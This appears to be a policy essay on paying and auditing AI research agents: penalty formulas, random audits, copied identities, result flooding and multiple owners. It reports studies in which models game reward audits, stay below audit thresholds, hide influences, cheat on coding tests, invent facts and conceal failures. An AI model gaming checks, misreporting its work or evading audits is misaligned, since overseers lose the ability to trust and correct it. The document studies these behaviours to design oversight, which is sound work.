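Whatever anyone's motives, a replicator needs compute to rerun an experiment, and the guaranteed units provide it. The case for flat pay as an incentive comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which bonuses for measured work can draw effort away from unmeasured work. The theory is well established and applies best to the agents' owners. But the nearest evidence, on funding that tolerates early failure, is about exploration by scientists, not checking. Guaranteed pay also gives nobody a reason to check carefully, since a replicator that barely looks at a result gets the same 8 units.

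The scheme keeps some attribution pay because flat pay alone gives owners no reason to supply a better proposer or experimenter. Fairly strong evidence, especially from Italy, shows that scientists respond to such metrics, though much of it shows them producing more of whatever is counted. The case for cutting the metric's share to 30 units comes from Wang and Huang's model, in which a weaker reward for measured work protects unmeasured work if total effort is fixed. Nobody seems to have tested a cap with either scientists or agents. Its obvious drawback is that a proposer that has reached the 12-unit cap earns nothing more for a better idea.

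The panel has the weakest evidence behind it. British research assessments show that metrics miss much of what expert reviewers value, but reviewers also disagree with each other. Trials of narrative CVs have not yet shown that panels reward the broader contributions applicants describe. Experiments on language models support audits most directly, but they used audits to train models, not to divide pay.

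### How large a penalty must be

Suppose that gaming the metric gains an agent *g* units if nobody notices, and that an audit catches it with probability *p*. In that case the agent loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. On average, gaming earns (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*, so it is unprofitable if

*F* ≥ *g*(1 − *p*) / *p*

Let *g* be 10, and suppose an audit detects gaming 80% of the time. If the sponsor audits 5% of results, *p* is 4% and the penalty must be at least 240 units. If it audits 40%, *p* is 32% and a penalty of about 21 units is enough. The experimenter earns 23 units per cycle under the mix, so the smaller penalty would cost it slightly less than one cycle's income, and the larger would cost it more than ten cycles' income.

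Large penalties are also a problem when audits raise false alarms. If an audit costs 0.2 units, the outside auditor's 4 units pay for 20 audits per cycle. An auditor that wrongly flags 5% of honest results will accuse about one honest agent per cycle. Fining that agent 240 units would take more than twice the entire group's budget.

By this formula, a rare severe audit can deter gaming as well as a frequent mild one. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* when they trained a small model with audits. An audit replaced the ordinary reward with a better judge's score and fined the model if the ordinary reward had been much too high. They kept the average fine constant and varied how often it applied. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training 71.4% of the time when 20% of answers were audited with mild fines,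 but only 67.2% of the time when 2% were audited with severe ones. Without audits, the figure was 66.6%. This may be partly because one huge fine can dominate a training update, so the result might not hold for an owner who pays fines in money.

The sponsor should choose most audits at random. Wang and colleagues found that a random check was about as effective as one aimed at a suspicious answer. They also saw a slight, statistically uncertain sign that the model was learning to stay just below the threshold that triggered a targeted check. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to report which parts of a question influenced their answer. If the auditor mainly checks the parts that a model calls important, the model can avoid scrutiny by claiming that no part was important. Giving every part some chance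 of a check, whatever the model reports, removes that advantage. When the researchers stated the payoffs explicitly, five commercial models switched between hiding and telling the truth almost exactly as the theory predicts. In this payment scheme, auditing only what agents claim in their accounts would similarly reward vague accounts, so the sponsor should draw its audit sample from the logs.

Auditors need incentives too. Suppose an audit costs the auditor 1 unit and each fault it catches earns 5. Auditing loses money once fewer than one in five results are faulty, so the auditor cuts back and gaming becomes profitable again. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the equilibrium amount of cheating depends only on the auditor's rewards. In that model, a heavier penalty for cheating reduces auditing at equilibrium but leaves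 the amount of cheating unchanged.

The mix avoids this by paying for each assigned audit, whatever it finds. But an auditor could then take the money without checking the work. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, points to a journal issue in which only one in fourteen articles with an open-data badge fully reproduced. The sponsor could plant known errors among the results and replace auditors that miss too many. The planted errors would also show whether the detection rate is 80%.

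### Who can bear a penalty

*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) analyses networks that pay independent suppliers for services such as data storage. A network can punish a supplier by keeping its deposit or cutting its future rewards. To deter cheating, the total loss from both penalties, multiplied by how much cheating raises the chance of failing an audit, must be at least the gain from cheating. If cheating doesn't raise that chance, no penalty based on the audit will work.

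In the research group, the sponsor could halve the guaranteed pay of any agent that failed an audit. The agent would lose 4 units per cycle, so a loss of 21 would take between five and six cycles, and a loss of 240 would take 60. But if a new identity costs nothing, the owner can abandon the punished agent and register another, losing only the deposit. The sponsor could collect a deposit of 21 by withholding a newcomer's first 21 units, which is one or two cycles' income for any of the five roles. Withholding 240 would mean at least ten cycles without pay, which few small owners could afford. Frequent audits therefore deter fraud and, by allowing a smaller deposit, keep the scheme open to small owners.

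Some gaming will probably remain. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proves that when everyone is audited at the same rate, deterring all gaming is optimal only if audits cost nothing. The agents with the least to lose are the last to stop gaming, and auditing enough to deter them may cost more than their gaming does.

A penalty must also fall on someone who responds to it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town in which ten agents based on the language model Grok could steal, attack one another and report crimes. In one study, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and offenders typically committed another crime within one simulated hour. That agent was not typical, because its instructions told it to create conflict. The other agents committed 11 crimes when a signed record could prove every reported crime,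 compared with 28 when proof depended on witnesses. Their instructions also told them how certain proof was, so this information may have mattered more than the record itself. In the research group, fining an agent whose instructions reward output may change nothing until its owner rewrites those instructions.

### Copying, flooding, easy tasks and good prose

Suppose the proposer's owner registers it under two names and, as can happen with Shapley values, its combined credit rises from 50% to 60%. Under pure attribution, the owner gains 10 units. Under the mix, each name would get 9 of the 30 attribution units, which is below the cap, so the owner would get 18 units instead of 12. Half of that 6-unit gain comes from avoiding the cap. The cap therefore has to apply per owner and the guaranteed pay per role, or both will encourage owners to register copies. If the sponsor can't tell which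 agents share an owner, the mix is only somewhat better than pure attribution.

Agents can easily produce a flood of results. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of coding agents broad topics and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers and 8 experimental programmes. At three working days each, one person would need more than seven months to check them all. Pure attribution by number of results would reward such a flood directly. The mix limits the reward, but the flood would still weaken the audits. Twenty audits cover 40% of 50 results but only 5% of 400, which raises the necessary penalty from 21 units to 240.

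An agent that faked all 350 extra results would almost certainly be caught, because the sponsor would audit about 17 of them. The greater danger is one valuable fake among hundreds of sound but trivial results. To keep the audit rate at 40%, the sponsor could charge 0.08 units per submission, the expected cost of auditing it. The sponsor should still choose and pay the auditor. Lovén warns against letting those who need a certificate pay the certifier, as happened with credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis.

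The mix does little to stop agents from choosing easy tasks. Suppose an easy experiment gives a positive result 90% of the time and a hard one 10%, but a positive result from the hard one is worth 20 times as much to the sponsor. The hard experiment is worth more than twice as much on average, yet a metric that counts positive results pays nine times as much on average for the easy one. Paying 30 units by this metric instead of 100 reduces the easy experiment's advantage but doesn't remove it. Guaranteed pay lets an experimenter survive a run of failures but gives it no reason to risk them. To correct this, the sponsor would have to weight results by importance or agree a price for each experiment before it starts. The replicator could also seek out results that are easy to reproduce, but here the mix helps, because the sponsor chooses what the replicator reruns.

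The mix could perform worse than pure attribution if persuasive writing sways the panel, which distributes 20 units partly on the basis of written accounts. Persuasive writing has no effect on an attribution metric that uses only logs. But if an AI reviewer calculates the attribution, writing can influence all 100 units under the pure scheme, and the mix does better. Lovén argues that AI-assisted grant proposals already converge on the vocabulary and structure that look fundable, regardless of how deep the ideas are.

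Agents could also learn bad habits if their owners train them on the decisions of a panel of AI judges. Wang and colleagues trained models with two AI judges that could not verify facts. One judge favoured signs of diligence, and models trained with it left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The other judge favoured confident detail, and models trained with it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and places in at least 97% of tests, up from 83% and 95%.

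More judges may not help much. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that nine AI judges can be worth about two independent votes, because they make the same mistakes. The panel would do better to read short claims with links to logs and to ignore any claim without a link. If all five agents use the same language model, their prose may be equally good, so it wouldn't favour any agent or help the panel compare their contributions.

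### Where agents differ from researchers

If an audit finds that one replicator has been skipping reruns, the operator can correct every copy by rewriting its instructions or retraining the model behind it, which a university cannot do with a scientist. Because identical copies share habits, auditing one also gives evidence about the others, so the sponsor may need fewer audits to find a common fault than it would for the same number of people. But checking one copy for shared faults would not reveal a manipulation by one owner, such as a planted result.

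The sponsor can log every command an agent runs, but full logs don't make the group easy to understand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when several agents plan and decide together, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that agents take steps faster than people can review them, and that the agents' own reports sometimes conceal failures.

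Agents also have no careers, so while a scientist may referee carefully at 30 to be trusted at 50, an agent benefits from a good reputation only if its operator uses past performance to decide its work, its budget or whether it keeps running. Gusev and Bernal Neira see an advantage here, since an operator can measure an agent's record directly, whereas people rarely check a scientist's reputation against anything. The sponsor could have the replicator rerun a hundred results with known faults before trusting it with real ones.

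Many scientists check their work because they think they should. Whether an agent does anything similar depends on its training. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of attempts. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every file change had no statistically reliable effect. But when the instructions included one more sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, there was no cheating in 280 further attempts across seven models. Much of the cheating may have come from ambiguous instructions. A sponsor should try clear instructions before designing penalties, and can choose models partly for how they behave when a shortcut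 is available.

The scheme should not rely on the models' self-reports. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut when Ozer and Nti asked it about hypothetical dilemmas. Kolt (2026) argues more broadly, in a law review article, that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

### Whether a single owner should pay anyone

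If one company owns all five agents, paying them just moves its own compute from one account to another. It could assign the work, give each agent what the work needs and pay nobody. This objection to the scheme is largely right. The company needs no incentive to supply a replicator, and it gains nothing by registering the proposer twice. It could drop the 30 attribution units and the panel, and spend the compute on whatever looks most useful next, much as Research City does.

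Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that agents with the same owner can still have different goals. Each agent knows things that its supervisor doesn't, monitoring everything takes a lot of resources, and some models have pursued goals that nobody gave them. They recommend the tools economists use for employees, including rewards. The problems they describe are a good reason to keep the audits, but not necessarily to pay the agents, who may not respond to payment.

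Even if nobody gets paid, the company can still use scores to decide which agents to keep. It should then compare agents only within the same role, proposer or replicator, so that it doesn't remove every replicator because of a low score for positive results.

### Whether better verification will solve the problem

Better verification would shrink the problem. Software can already check formal proofs completely, and agents can rerun computations that no human referee would have time to repeat. As detection improves, the necessary penalty falls, and the sponsor can pay for more kinds of work directly.

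But verification software also needs checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe agents that built a system for calculating bounds in hard optimisation problems, with certificates that a separate program could verify. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 problems. In a later audit, an agent found that the verifier had accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 bounds survived a recheck, although nobody showed that any of the others were false. If the sponsor had paid per certified bound, the audit would have cut the group's pay by 30%.

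Formal checks also can't show whether anyone needed the result, whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, or which mistakes the experimenter avoided because it expected a replication.

A good measure may stop working over time. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that AI systems adapt to tests faster than institutions do, because developers can feed test results into training. The essay recommends using several separate measures, checking regularly that each still tracks what it should, and setting an expiry date for any that nobody revalidates. In the mix, the sponsor could let the metric for the 30 units lapse after, say, ten cycles unless a fresh sample of expert judgements supported it. If it lapsed, the units could go to the role budgets until someone produced a better metric.

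### When the agents have different owners

Payment becomes necessary when the agents have different owners, because each owner can take its agent elsewhere. If the reviewer costs 12 units per cycle to run, its owner loses 7 under pure attribution and will probably withdraw it. Under the mix, the owner makes a profit of 3.5. This may be the best argument for the mix, since it assumes only that owners want to avoid losing money, not that pay makes anyone more careful.

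To stop an owner from confirming its own fake results, the sponsor should draw each replicator and auditor at random from agents with other owners, and verify ownership before paying anyone. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations using agents secure audit rights, access to incident records and independent review. The sponsor would have to make these conditions of entry to the research group, because an owner accused of fraud has little reason to hand over its logs.

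Someone also has to keep the shared record accurate. In another study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's agents among three organisations and let one of them host the platform. With an honest host, no crimes took place. When they programmed the host to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. When every organisation checked each action against its own copy of a shared record, the same cheating led to no crimes or false convictions.

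This outcome follows largely from the design, since the cheating host had no say over its own agents' actions. The researchers also helped design the system they tested. The agents' behaviour was less predictable. Those from the honest organisations kept reporting crimes to a host that ignored them, and no agent proposed removing one of the cheating organisation's agents. A sponsor therefore can't count on the agents to notice a dishonest record-keeper and leave. The agents' owners would need their own copies of the log and someone to read them.
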